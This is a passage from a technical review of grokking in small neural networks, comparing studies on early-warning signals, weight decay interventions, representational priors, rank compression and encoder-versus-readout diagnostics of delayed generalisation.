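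Measuring loss instead of accuracy doesn't always reveal the progress. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), networks learned to report whether a few hidden positions in a string of bits held an odd number of 1s. With three hidden positions, a network that has found two of them still does no better than chance, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. The training curves stayed flat for a long time, then improved abruptly.

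The theoretical analysis shows that, averaged over all inputs, the gradient (the direction in which training changes the weights) slightly favours the relevant positions. Each step therefore strengthens the solution a little, though neither the loss nor the error rate shows it. So the network does not find the relevant positions by random search.

But some sharp curves may have no such history. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to judge whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. This rule forms a single checkerboard pattern in the table of pairs, so they could compute the restricted loss by keeping only that pattern. In the four runs they examined, the restricted loss stayed near chance through almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. The pattern was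 also nearly absent from the last hidden layer until the network generalised. Either the rule formed late, or it developed in a form that these measures can't detect.

### The search for an early warning

The restricted loss is a poor forecasting tool even when it changes early, because computing it requires the key frequencies, which researchers get from the finished network. Choosing the frequencies afterwards also favours finding early progress, because the researcher tracks only those the network ended up using. A network that never generalises may have no key frequencies, so it isn't clear what the negative control should be. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't predict when the jump will happen.

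A measure that needs neither the finished mechanism nor the held-out labels would be more useful. Mehendale and Chopra tested one candidate, the periodicity of the units. They take the Fourier transform of a unit's weights over the 97 numbers, scale the squared magnitudes to sum to 1, then square each scaled value and add the results. A unit that follows a single cosine wave scores 1/2, because the transform splits the wave equally between a frequency and its mirror image. Four equally strong waves give 1/8, and weights with no structure give about 0.02 to 0.03.

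They then set an alarm to go off when average periodicity rose three standard deviations above its mean from an initial stretch of training. With an initial stretch of 5,000 steps, the alarm went off before the onset in all 14 transformers that generalised, typically by 5,250 steps. It also went off in all seven transformers that never generalised. In the multilayer perceptrons, it went off in all 15 that generalised and in all five trained on shuffled answers.

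The apparent warning time in the perceptrons came from the method. The alarm went off almost as soon as the initial stretch ended, so a stretch of 2,500 steps gave a warning of 10,000 steps, and a stretch of 10,000 steps gave a warning of 2,500. The control shows that a rise in periodicity is not a sign of approaching generalisation, though it doesn't show that memorising networks become as periodic as generalising ones.

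Mehendale and Chopra tested 63 combinations of measure, initial stretch and threshold as alarms on the perceptrons. Only one, which used the size of the gradient, caught all 15 onsets with no false alarms. When they shortened the initial stretch from 5,000 steps to 2,500, the same measure gave a false alarm in all five controls. With so many combinations, one success may be luck, and they call the result exploratory.

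### From precedence to cause

A signal that appears only before generalisation does not necessarily cause it. Weight decay, for instance, could cause both and affect the signal sooner. Statistical tests of order don't rule this out. A Granger test checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of another, and Mehendale and Chopra, who used it, say that it captures only temporal order. To establish a cause, researchers have to intervene in training.

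In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) both observed training and intervened in it. Xu measured the curvature of the loss by training on two small batches of examples in one order, then in the reverse order, and comparing the resulting weights. On a flat or evenly sloping surface, the order makes no difference. In the main setting, the difference between the two sets of weights began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation in every run that generalised. But it also grew 30- to 50-fold on two operations on which the networks never generalised.

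Xu found that the attention weights move mostly within a small subspace during training. Suppressing the part of the gradient outside that subspace prevented generalisation, and stronger suppression had a greater effect. Artificially increasing the curvature measure, by contrast, had no effect, so a higher value is not enough to bring generalisation forward. The suppression result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the subspace had at most a few dozen dimensions in a network with about 290,000 weights. Blocking everything outside it removes most of the ways the network could learn anything.

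Lin and Wang used a much smaller intervention. On the even-or-odd task, they copied the network in the middle of its plateau and raised or lowered the copy's weight decay by at most 5%. After 500 epochs they restored the original value and trained the copy until it generalised. They repeated this from starting points 25 epochs apart, with ten changes of different sizes and directions at each.

In the main example, changing the weight decay before about epoch 5,000 sped up or delayed generalisation in no consistent order. After that, more weight decay brought generalisation forward, less delayed it, and larger changes had larger effects. This pattern was in place roughly 4,000 epochs before the unaltered network reached 90% accuracy, while accuracy was still at chance and the restricted loss had barely moved. The total size of the weights had also changed by no more than about 4% since the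 network fitted its training cases. The network's response to training had therefore changed well before its accuracy improved.

Lin and Wang also compared the solutions that the altered and unaltered networks reached. When the change was made early in the plateau, the straight line between their weights passed through networks with high test loss, so even a small change could lead to a distinct solution. This barrier almost vanished for later changes, which mostly affected when the network reached its solution.

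This pattern is evidence about mechanism, but it doesn't work as an early warning because the researchers had to train every altered copy to the end to see it. The method also has no obvious negative control, since a network that never generalises has no arrival time to shift. For the even-or-odd task, Lin and Wang screened 1,000 runs, of which 177 ended with at least 95% test accuracy, and analysed 30 with long plateaus and sharp jumps. They didn't screen runs for a task using addition modulo 67, and all 16 showed the same broad pattern.

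### Injecting the right structure and the wrong one

Changing weight decay affects the whole network, so a more specific test is to push the network towards a particular internal organisation. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) did this with a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. A second training objective drew the network's internal states together for pairs in the same group and pushed them apart for pairs in different groups. The experiment varied only the grouping.

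The true grouping put pairs with the same sum together, such as (50, 60) and (3, 10), which both give 13. It added no new answers, since the training labels already contain the sums. The sibling grouping, which was related but wrong, used a − b, so it put (50, 60) with (3, 13). The random grouping had groups of the same sizes as the true one, but the network could satisfy it only by memorising which pairs belonged together.

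The extra objective also made the weights two to three times larger, which could itself affect grokking. As a control, Howe trained networks without the objective but forced their total weight size to match that of the networks trained with the true grouping throughout training. Every network had 50,000 epochs to generalise.

| Training | Runs that generalised | Fastest onset (epoch) |
|---|---|---|
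| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 5,500 |
| True grouping | 22 of 30 | 2,000 |
| Sibling grouping | 14 of 15 | 12,950 |
| Random grouping | 0 of 20 | None |
| Ordinary, with matched weight size | 0 of 15 | None |

The content of the grouping clearly matters, because the random version used the same objective at the same strengths and failed every time. The matched networks also failed, so larger weights can't explain the successes. But these networks are an incomplete control, because their scores became extreme, with confidence above 99%, while the grouping objective kept confidence at about 60–70%. The random grouping also kept scores moderate and still prevented generalisation, so moderate scores alone can't explain the successes either.

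It is less clear that the true grouping helped. Ordinary training succeeded in every run, but eight of the 30 runs with the true grouping failed. At the strongest setting, the typical run took 80% as long to generalise as ordinary training from the same starting weights. At the two weaker settings, it took about 20% longer. The 30 runs also used the same ten random seeds at each of three strengths, so they are not independent.

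Howe suspected that the growth in weight size was hiding a benefit, and tested this by keeping the true grouping while making the weight size follow the same course as in ordinary training. All ten runs at the strongest setting then generalised, at a median of 6.6 times the ordinary speed. This is the best evidence in the study that building the right structure shortens the delay, because the weights are the same size as usual. Fixing the weight size at a lower constant value sped up generalisation 8.6 times, but some of that gain may not come from the grouping, since Howe cites other work in which smaller weights speed up grokking by themselves.

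Howe also reports that none of the 51 runs that generalised in the main experiment did so before its internal structure began to change. The criterion for change was easy to meet, requiring only that held-out pairs cluster slightly by their sum or that eight frequencies hold more than 45% of the embedding's power. One stalled run reached 54% on the second measure but had only 28% held-out accuracy when training ended. No run had more than 80% of its power in eight frequencies without generalising.

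### Why the wrong sibling did little harm

The sibling grouping is wrong for addition, but it needs almost the same ingredients. To represent a difference, a network can place a and b on the same circles and use the same products of cosines and sines as for a sum. In the formula for the cosine, the minus sign between the products becomes a plus:

cos(w(a−b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) + sin(wa)sin(wb)

The circles are the features, and the sign between the products determines which rule the network computes. Training a network to group pairs by difference therefore gives it features that addition can use, but it must still find the right combination. The results fit this account, since nearly all the sibling runs generalised but typically took about 25% longer than ordinary training from the same starting weights.

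Unlike the sibling, the random grouping forces the network to memorise, so the two differ in more than their features. A follow-up, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), tested a grouping that a network can learn without storing individual pairs. It divided the numbers into bands of ten, so that (50, 60) shared a group with (53, 64). This gave 100 groups of about 28 training pairs each, close to the 97 groups of about 29 in the true grouping. Howe reports that only one of 15 runs generalised, so a grouping that is orderly and learnable can still do harm.

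Periodic features can express bands at frequency 1, where the numbers lie in order around the circle and each band is an arc, so Howe's explanation that they cannot is too strong as a general claim. At the higher frequencies that networks often learn, neighbouring numbers can land far apart, and periodic features represent bands poorly. The failure may therefore reflect the frequencies that training tends to produce, as well as what circles can represent.

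A network that subtracts could score as high as one that adds on measures such as periodicity and the concentration of the embedding's power in a few frequencies. Yet for the pair (50, 60), the subtracting network would output 87 and the adding network 13. These measures can show that a network has features suited to a family of relations, but to find out which relation it has learned, a researcher has to examine how it combines those features.

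## Whether compression comes before, during or after generalisation

If a network had to compress before it could generalise, compression would always come first. Recent studies of small networks on similar tasks disagree about whether it does. *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) reports that the dimension of a network's activations always collapses before the network generalises, and that forcing an early collapse made generalisation up to 52 times faster. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) report that the two events coincide. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same result: validation loss drops as all the weight matrices become low-rank, and neither change happens without enough weight decay.

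Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, finds instead that the embedding finishes compressing 17,000 to 18,000 steps after generalisation, about as long as the networks took to generalise. In Mehendale and Chopra's perceptron, compression also starts after the onset of generalisation. In their transformer, it happens during the transition and is steepest about 900 steps after the onset.

The papers by Kazanskii, Truong, and Mehendale and Chopra are preprints with no journal or conference listed, so they have probably not been peer reviewed. The 2024 paper is also a preprint, although Yunis and colleagues presented related work at a workshop that year.

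| Study | Object and measure | Sign of compression | Sign of generalisation | Network | Comparison | Order found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazanskii | Activations of the deepest hidden layer; participation ratio | Below 50% of the starting value | Above 99.9% held-out accuracy for 100 steps | Perceptrons and transformers | Networks without the forced collapse | Compression first |
| Yunis and colleagues | All weight matrices; rank | Low rank in every matrix | Drop in validation loss | Networks for arithmetic and for images | Weaker weight decay | Together |
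| Truong, perceptron | Embedding weights; effective rank | 90% of the remaining fall complete | 90% held-out accuracy | Two layers, total weight size held fixed | Seven to nine weight sizes | 17,000–18,000 steps after |
| Truong, transformer | Embedding weights; effective rank | 90% of the remaining fall complete | 90% held-out accuracy | One layer, no LayerNorm | Seven weight sizes | About 27,000 steps after |
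| Mehendale and Chopra, perceptron | First-layer weights; effective rank | Below 99% of the peak | 95% held-out accuracy | One hidden layer | Five networks trained on shuffled answers | About 6,400 steps after |
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | Input weights of the middle layer; effective rank | Steepest fall after step 4,000 | 95% held-out accuracy | One layer, no LayerNorm | Seven networks that never generalised | Starts 1,900 steps before, steepest 900 after |

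The measures differ. The participation ratio is (Σμᵢ)²/Σμᵢ², where the μᵢ are the variances of the activations along their principal directions. Like effective rank, it equals 4 for four directions of equal variance. The participation ratio and Truong's version of effective rank use squared singular values, while Mehendale and Chopra's version uses them unsquared. For singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the unsquared effective rank is 3.5, the squared one is 2.3 and the participation ratio is 1.7. If the strongest direction grows, the squared measures fall further.

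### How one curve gives three answers

Each study also uses a different point on the falling curve to date compression, so the studies could disagree even if their networks did not differ. Suppose a measure falls steadily from 100 to 50 by step 4,000. It stays there until step 10,000, falls to 20 by step 14,000, and then falls more slowly to 10 by step 34,000. The network generalises at step 12,000, when the measure is at 35.

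Kazanskii's standard for compression is a fall to half the starting value, which happens at step 4,000, 8,000 steps before generalisation. Mehendale and Chopra's standard for the transformer is the steepest fall after step 4,000, which happens around step 12,000, together with generalisation. Truong's standard is that 90% of the fall remaining at generalisation is complete. Here that means falling from 35 to 12.5, which takes until step 29,000, 17,000 steps after generalisation.

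Truong's definition also considers only steps after generalisation, so under it compression can never come first. The length of the delay depends on the tolerance. When Truong required only 80% of the remaining fall, the delay in the perceptrons shrank to about 11,000 steps, and with 95% it grew to about 25,000. Truong therefore claims only that the delay is at least 10,000 steps.

Kazanskii's thresholds make compression more likely to appear before generalisation, because halving the dimension is a loose standard for compression and 99.9% accuracy is a strict one for generalisation. In networks trained without intervention, the dimension halved at 15,000–25,000 steps, and generalisation followed at 250,000–500,000. A lower accuracy threshold would shorten this gap by an unknown amount. The paper also describes the dimension as staying high for most of training and collapsing sharply near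 the transition, which is hard to reconcile with its halving in the first tenth of training.

Whether compression and generalisation seem to happen together also depends on the scale. A gap of 900 steps is under 4% of a 25,000-step run, so on a plot of the whole run, Mehendale and Chopra's transformers would seem to compress and generalise at the same time.

### The decay of the starting weights

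Weight decay causes part of the early fall in rank by removing the random starting values, whether or not the network ever generalises. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, this lowered the effective rank of the middle layer's input matrix to about 60% of its starting value, where it levelled off before a second, sharp drop.

The share of the fall that comes after the generalisation onset therefore depends on where the count starts. For this matrix, the share is 63% counted from the plateau, but only about 32% counted from step 0. For the embedding, 78% of the fall counted from step 0 comes before the onset. Truong also counted from step 0, in a similar transformer, and found that 87% came before the onset. The two studies' results for the same matrix and starting point therefore nearly agree, even though their headline results seem to conflict.

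The second drop is linked to generalisation. Across Mehendale and Chopra's 29 successful runs, the step at which the drop was steepest had a correlation of 0.99 with the step at which generalisation began. If the drop were a delayed effect of memorisation, it would have come at about the same step in every run, because all the networks had memorised their training cases by step 250.

Comparing networks at the same step gives the same result. At step 15,000, the 21 networks that had generalised needed about 22 directions to hold 99% of the matrix's squared size. The eight that had yet to generalise needed 67, and the one that never did needed 81. The number of directions began to drop when held-out accuracy averaged 34%, and in 28 of the 29 runs accuracy had already passed 10%. Generalisation was therefore under way but far from complete when the drop began.

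Even within one network, the order depends on the measure. Mehendale and Chopra's output direction count for the same matrix had fallen halfway about 860 steps before the onset, while effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after the onset. The outputs stopped depending on the spare directions before those directions had fully shrunk.

### Normalisation, the optimiser and the task

Truong trained otherwise identical transformers with and without LayerNorm, a common component that recentres and rescales the activations at each position. By the time the network generalised, 87% of the embedding's compression was complete without LayerNorm, compared with only 25% with it. This difference could explain why some transformers seem to compress early and others late, but the comparison used few seeds and at most 60,000 steps, so the percentages are rough.

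It isn't clear why LayerNorm has this effect. One possibility is that a network whose answers don't depend on the size of its activations can generalise while its embedding is still high-rank. Truong specified a test of this idea in advance, using a transformer that rescaled only the embedding's output. That network had completed 90% of its compression by the time it generalised, much like the network without normalisation, so Truong rejected the explanation.

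In Mehendale and Chopra's perceptron, the late compression comes largely from the optimiser, AdamW. It divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's gradient plus a small constant, ε. Once the network fits its data, the gradients become much smaller than ε, and AdamW acts like plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000. This makes the strongest directions grow, which lowers the effective rank.

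The researchers tested this by continuing three networks from step 20,000 with other values of ε. With the usual 10⁻⁸, effective rank fell from 115 to 105. With 10⁻⁹ it fell to 95, but with 10⁻⁶ it rose to 118. Accuracy stayed at 100% throughout, so a network can apply the relation equally well whether its rank rises or falls afterwards. These perceptrons also generalised without weight decay, and their rank then fell by 15% instead of the usual 10%. Yunis and colleagues' finding that generalisation and the fall in rank both need enough weight decay therefore doesn't extend to these networks.

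The order may also depend on the task. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much of the attention weights' movement during training lay along a single direction. This share fell before generalisation in modular arithmetic and in a task about nested brackets. In SCAN, where a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, the share fell after generalisation. The SCAN network was also larger and had a different architecture, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

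### Stopping or measuring too early

The moment of generalisation is a poor time to measure how compact a solution is. Truong showed this by training perceptrons whose total weight size was fixed at a multiple of the size at which an unconstrained network generalises. At generalisation, the embedding's effective rank was 46 for a multiple of 1.00 and 48 for 1.05. By step 200,000, it had fallen only to 42 in the first network but to 12 in the second. The first network also levelled off at about 99% held-out accuracy, so it never fully generalised.

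In the perceptrons that compressed, the value at generalisation was typically 3.3 times the final value. In transformers trained to convergence, it was 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value.

Truong wrote an audit program to catch such errors. It reads a log of accuracy and rank, and dates generalisation and compression separately. It flags runs that ended before the rank settled and sets aside networks that never fully generalised. It also checks that the final rank has levelled off, since a rank that looks final can be temporary. Some perceptrons held a rank of about 22 after generalising, then dropped to about 4 much later as their weights doubled in size.

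Truong's own early results also needed correcting. With five weight sizes, compression on the addition task seemed to happen later at larger weight sizes (rank correlation 0.95). With nine sizes, the correlation fell to 0.29.

A short training run can end before a late fall in rank. Mehendale and Chopra stopped their transformers at step 25,000, only 4,000 steps after the slowest one generalised. Their timing of the steepest fall is fairly reliable, because a slow decline afterwards wouldn't change it. Their figure of 63% for the share of compression after the onset is less reliable, because further compression would raise it.

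These differences can explain much of the disagreement between studies of weights. They less easily explain the long gap between collapse and generalisation in the activations Kazanskii studied. Applying every study's measure and threshold to the same saved checkpoints would show how much of that gap comes from the definitions.

### Capping the rank

Knowing whether compression comes before, during or after generalisation wouldn't show whether one causes the other. If low rank helps a network generalise, forcing the network to have low rank should make it generalise sooner. Mehendale and Chopra imposed low rank by replacing a weight matrix W with a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. The rank of AB can't exceed r, however training changes A and B.

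However, writing a matrix as a product changes training even when r is too large to limit the matrix's rank. With a single weight w = ab, a gradient step of size η changes w by about −ηg(a² + b²), where g is the gradient with respect to w, so the step grows with the factors. Weight decay also changes, because it now penalises a² + b², which is at least 2|w|, instead of w². For w = 0.01, the penalty is at least 0.02 instead of 0.0001, so decay pushes small weights towards zero much harder. In a matrix, the same happens to singular directions with small singular values.

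The proper baseline is therefore a factorised full-rank control, a network that also uses a product AB but with r large enough to allow any rank. The table gives the mean onset step of the runs that generalised, with the number of such runs in brackets.

| Form of the matrix | Perceptron, first layer | Transformer, middle layer input | Transformer, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12,483 (3 of 3) | 10,500 (5 of 5) | 10,500 (5 of 5) |
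| Product, full rank | 1,667 (3 of 3) | 14,100 (5 of 5) | 18,050 (5 of 5) |
| Product, rank at most 32 | 4,133 (3 of 3) | 14,350 (5 of 5) | 15,750 (1 of 5) |
| Product, rank at most 24 | – | 16,312 (4 of 5) | 16,312 (4 of 5) |
| Product, rank at most 16 | None (0 of 3) | 16,417 (3 of 5) | None (0 of 5) |
| Product, rank at most 8 | None (0 of 3) | 12,500 (1 of 5) | None (0 of 5) |

The perceptron capped at rank 32 generalised three times faster than the ordinary one because it was factorised, not because its rank was low. The full-rank product generalised about 2.5 times faster than the capped one, so the cap slowed generalisation. The full-rank product also generalised when its effective rank was at its highest, about 106, after an early dip to 77.

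The perceptron's solution uses most of its directions, so a cap may leave it too few. The transformer is a fairer test because its solution needs only about 13 directions in the middle layer's input matrix and 8 in the embedding, yet caps above those numbers still didn't help. The averages leave out failed runs, which makes the tight caps look better than they were. With five runs per setting, the experiment could miss a small benefit, but it would have shown a large speed-up. The embedding probably did worse at rank 32 than at 24 by chance.

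The researchers also tried a softer constraint on the perceptron, a penalty on the sum of the first layer's singular values. It lowered the effective rank to 79 before generalisation, compared with 116 without the penalty, and delayed the start of generalisation from step 12,700 to step 16,200. Stronger penalties prevented learning altogether.

### Penalising spare dimensions

Kazanskii's method, Geometric Dimensionality Regularization, acts on activations instead of weights. It works as follows:

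1. Train the network normally for the first 2,000 steps (1,000 for transformers), so that it can fit its training cases.

2. In each hidden layer, compute the variances μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … of the activations along their principal directions.

3. Choose a target dimension d and add λ(μ_{d+1} + μ_{d+2} + …) to the loss, raising λ gradually from zero. This penalises any variation outside the d strongest directions.

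On modular addition, perceptrons trained without the penalty took 362,000 steps on average to meet the strict accuracy standard. With the best settings they took about 7,000, which gives the factor of 52. That factor is large in good part because the baseline was slow, but a change of this size is unlikely to be noise.

It is less clear that the lower dimension caused the speed-up. The penalty lowers the dimension directly, so it is unsurprising that the faster networks also collapsed earlier. If compression itself caused the speed-up, a tighter target might help more, but targets of 8 or fewer gave slower and less consistent results than targets of 16 to 64. The loosest target tested, 64, gave the best average.

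A network can also reduce the penalty without reducing its dimension, by shrinking its activations. Halving every activation divides each μ, and therefore the penalty, by four, but leaves the participation ratio unchanged. Smaller activations may be enough to speed up generalisation, since *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* reports speed-ups of up to 6 times from a penalty on their size alone. *The Geometric Origin of Grokking* also claims faster generalisation from a loss that pushes the representations of different symbols apart. Pushing them apart needn't raise their dimension, but the result suggests that several kinds of pressure on representations can shorten the delay.

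The regularisation result and the rank caps don't strictly contradict each other. Mehendale and Chopra imposed low rank from the first step, while Kazanskii waited until step 2,000 and found that starting at step 500 or 1,000 was slower and less reliable. Compression might hinder a network until it has learned useful features and help it afterwards. A cap on one weight matrix also differs from a penalty on the activations of every hidden layer.

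### An experiment that could decide

To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could train one network until it has memorised its training cases, copy it several times, and continue training each copy under a different constraint. Like Howe's experiments with matched weight size, this would separate two things that the original intervention changes together.

| Constraint on the copy | Expected if lower dimension is the cause | Expected if smaller activations are the cause |
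|---|---|---|
| None | Usual delay | Usual delay |
| Kazanskii's penalty | Early generalisation | Early generalisation |
| The same penalty, with total variance held at its usual level | Early generalisation | Usual delay |
| Total variance lowered equally, with dimension held at its usual level | Usual delay | Early generalisation |
| Dimension kept high, with total variance at its usual level | Late or no generalisation | Usual delay |

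To include the rank caps, the researcher would train a second network with full-rank products from the start. At the same checkpoint, the researcher would cut one copy's products to a lower rank and keep them there, while another copy continued without a limit. If the capped copy generalised sooner, the timing of the constraint would explain why Mehendale and Chopra found no benefit.

The copy whose dimension stays high tests a separate claim, that a network must compress to generalise. If that copy generalised on time, compression would not be necessary, even if forcing compression at the right moment could shorten the delay.

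## How the order of changes locates what changed

When a network's held-out accuracy jumps, its internal representation of the inputs may have just improved, or the representation may have been good for some time and only the final layer has changed. Accuracy depends on both, so it can jump in either case. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by measuring the representation and the final layer separately at every checkpoint and comparing when each one changes.

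### Encoder and readout

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) write a network as f(x) = Wφ(x). The encoder φ, which includes every layer up to the last set of activations, turns an input into a list of numbers. The readout W, the final linear layer, turns that list into a score for each possible answer. The researchers track the two parts with three main measures, none of which requires knowing the algorithm.

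1. The critical dimension measures how robustly the encoder separates inputs with different answers. Take the representations for two answers, project them onto a random subspace, and check whether a flat boundary still separates them. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time, so a lower value is better.

2. The linear probe gap compares the network with a fresh readout. Freeze the encoder, train a new readout on the same training cases with strong weight decay, and compare its accuracy with the network's own. If the new readout does much better on held-out cases, the encoder is good and the old readout is at fault.

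3. Kernel alignment measures whether inputs with the same answer have similar representations. It compares the inner products of all pairs of representations with a table of which pairs share an answer. Under idealised conditions, a higher value means that a new readout starting from zero would make faster initial progress.

Suppose an encoder represents each input by two numbers. Two inputs with answer A are at (1, s) and (1, −s), and two with answer B are at (−1, s) and (−1, −s). Only the first number matters for the answer.

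| Irrelevant spread s | Accuracy of the best readout | Random lines that separate A from B | Critical dimension | Kernel alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% | 80% | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 100% | 20% | 2 | 0.11 |

The best readout is perfect in both cases because it can give the second number no weight. But when the second number varies widely, few directions separate the answers, so a readout fitted to a small training set is more likely to use a poor direction.

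### Progress before the onset

Chou and colleagues used these measures to test an earlier explanation of grokking. According to *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), a network first fits its training cases with features that hardly differ from their random starting values, and adapts its features only later. On a strict reading of this explanation, the critical dimension should stay constant until generalisation begins.

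They trained perceptrons and transformers on addition modulo 113, on the composition of reorderings of five objects, and on the parity of three hidden bits among 40. They define the onset as the point where held-out accuracy passes 5% of its final value, or 60% accuracy on the parity task, so accuracy has barely begun to rise by then. Depending on the task and the network, between 5% and 50% of the total fall in critical dimension on held-out cases came before the onset, compared with about 20% to 80% on training cases.

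The encoder was therefore already improving before accuracy rose. It's less clear how much of this improvement happened on the plateau, because the figures also include the period before the network had fitted its training cases. Each setting had only three runs, and the parity transformer grokked clearly in just one of them. The comparison networks all generalised promptly, so they don't show whether critical dimension also falls in a network that only memorises. The periodicity of units, for example, rose in both kinds of network.

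Before the onset, kernel alignment was higher on training cases than on held-out cases. In the perceptron that composed reorderings, this gap peaked around the time the network had fitted its training cases, then shrank as it generalised. Kernel alignment is calculated from the encoder's representations and the correct answers alone, without the readout's weights. The gap therefore shows directly that the encoder had grouped the trained cases by answer before it grouped the unseen ones. Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout was biased towards the training cases. The gap supports this only indirectly, because a readout trained on those representations would inherit the bias.

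The gap was much smaller in networks that generalised without a delay, but the delay wasn't the only difference. One of the comparison perceptrons trained on 75% of its table instead of 42%, and its readout started from weights 100 times smaller. More training data could by itself make trained and unseen cases look more alike.

The conclusion also depends on where researchers divide the network. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) treated everything after the embedding as the decoder. Restricting the decoder with dropout made the network generalise sooner, in under 1,000 steps. Both papers attribute the delay in generalisation to a later part of the network that fits the training cases too soon, but that part is most of the network in the 2022 paper and a single layer in Chou and colleagues' paper.

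### Delayed generalisation on handwritten digits

A similar accuracy curve can have a different cause. *Omnigrok*, described earlier, produced delayed generalisation on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Chou and colleagues repeated this with 1,000 training images and starting weights six times their usual size. The perceptron fitted its training images early, and its held-out accuracy rose much later, to around 80%.

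The measures changed in the opposite direction from those in the arithmetic networks, which were slowly building a better representation. Before the onset, a fresh linear probe became less accurate and the critical dimension rose, so training was making the encoder worse. The gap between training and held-out accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests that the readout had overfitted. Chou and colleagues call this case spurious grokking because the delay came from a badly fitted readout on top of a deteriorating encoder.

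With ordinary starting weights and 10,000 images, the delay and both warning signs disappeared. This supports the diagnosis, but the comparison changed both the starting weights and the amount of data, so it doesn't show which of them damaged the encoder.

Large starting weights can also delay generalisation when there is no encoder to damage. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) found that in linear models, the starting weights rescale the training and held-out losses, which changes how long accuracy takes to reach its maximum. The delay then comes from the scale of the weights and the way accuracy is scored. A linear model's features are its fixed inputs, so a probe's accuracy would stay constant. Probe accuracy fell in the MNIST network, so scale and scoring can't fully explain the delay there.

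### A timeline relative to the onset

Mehendale and Chopra's transformers provide a more detailed example. For each of the 29 that generalised, the researchers counted steps from its onset, the first step at which it reached 95% held-out accuracy. The table gives the average time of each change, using the half-way point for the losses and direction counts, and the start and steepest point of the fall in effective rank.

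| Change | Steps from the onset | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss half-way down | −1,966 | 647 |
| Effective rank of the middle layer's input matrix starts its second fall | −1,888 | 992 |
| Excluded loss half-way up | −1,026 | 646 |
| Output direction count half-way down, middle layer's output matrix | −957 | 328 |
| The same, middle layer's input matrix | −862 | 503 |
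| The same, readout | −741 | 375 |
| The same, embedding | +26 | 488 |
| Effective rank of the middle layer's input matrix falls fastest | +905 | 506 |

The restricted loss, which measures how well the trigonometric circuit answers alone, had fallen half-way about 1,970 steps before the onset, so the circuit formed well before the network became accurate. The true lead is probably longer, because Mehendale and Chopra looked for the half-way point only within 3,000 steps of the onset. The loss averaged 2.09 at the start of that window. Guessing evenly among the answers gives a loss of about 4.6, so if the loss started near that level, it was already more than half-way down by then.

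The excluded loss rises as the network comes to need that circuit to answer its training cases. The gap of about 940 steps between the two half-way points suggests that the network built the circuit before removing the memorised solution. With 29 runs, each average is uncertain by only about 120 steps, so this order is fairly secure.

The date of the removal is less certain. The excluded loss already averaged 4.8 at the start of the window, slightly worse than uniform guessing. Its later half-way point therefore mostly reflects the period when the remaining outputs came to favour wrong answers more strongly, and some of the memorised solution may have been lost earlier.

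The output direction counts for the two middle-layer matrices and the readout fell at about the same time as the excluded loss rose. We would expect this if the network was removing memorised components that had used extra directions. The four changes were too close together for us to order them, since the checkpoints are 250 steps apart.

Growth in the circuit's outputs could also explain the falling counts. The output direction count's 10% tolerance is relative to the size of the network's outputs. If the circuit's outputs doubled while the memorised part stayed the same, the memorised part would be half as large by comparison, and the count could fall without anything being removed. Measuring the absolute size of the outputs outside the key frequencies would distinguish this growth from removal of the memorised part.

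The embedding narrowed around the onset, roughly 900 steps after the middle layer did. Both belong to the encoder, so dividing the network into only an encoder and a readout would hide this difference in timing.

The middle layer's effective rank fell fastest about 1,770 steps after its output direction count had fallen halfway. Weight decay can explain this lag, because over 1,770 steps it would shrink a direction that no longer receives any other updates to about 17% of its size. If so, halving the weight decay after the count has fallen should roughly double the lag. The dispute over whether compression comes before or after generalisation partly depends on which of these two changes a study measures.

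### What different combinations suggest

The same reasoning applies when two measures disagree at a single checkpoint, or when one changes and the other doesn't. Each combination has a natural explanation, but also other possible explanations that a further test can rule out.

| Pattern | Diagnosis it supports | Rival explanations | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe succeeds while the model fails | The encoder is good but the readout is badly fitted | The probe learned the task itself, or reads information the network doesn't use | Fit the probe on the model's training cases only, try it on an untrained encoder, and intervene on what it reads |
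| Interventions succeed while held-out accuracy is low | The variable is in place, but a later step turns it into wrong answers | The swaps produced only trained cases, or the search used too flexible a map | Score swaps that produce unseen cases separately, then retrain only the later layers |
| Accuracy is high while rank is high | The rule uses many directions | The network holds a large table, or leftover starting weights raise the rank | Swap an intermediate variable, count output directions, and train for longer |
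| Rank falls while accuracy stays flat | Directions the network no longer uses are shrinking | The starting weights are decaying, or the strongest directions are growing | Compare networks that never generalise, and change the weight decay or optimiser from one checkpoint |
| The circuit changes while accuracy stays flat | A new circuit is forming, or one solution is replacing another | The measure follows features the network doesn't use, or only the coordinates changed | Ablate the circuit at both checkpoints and exchange components between them |

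Chou and colleagues found the first pattern in an image classifier whose training labels included deliberate errors. A linear probe on the classifier's frozen encoder was more accurate on correctly labelled images than the classifier itself, so the encoder contained information that the readout wasn't using. The difference disappeared when they removed the wrong labels.

A probe can recover every sum from the hand-filled addition table only if the researcher fits it on all the pairs. If it were fitted on only 30% of them, it would fail on the rest, because those examples would not determine the weights for the other units. Intervening is a separate check, because a network may not yet use what a probe can read. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) claims that internal representations generally become readable before they affect the output.

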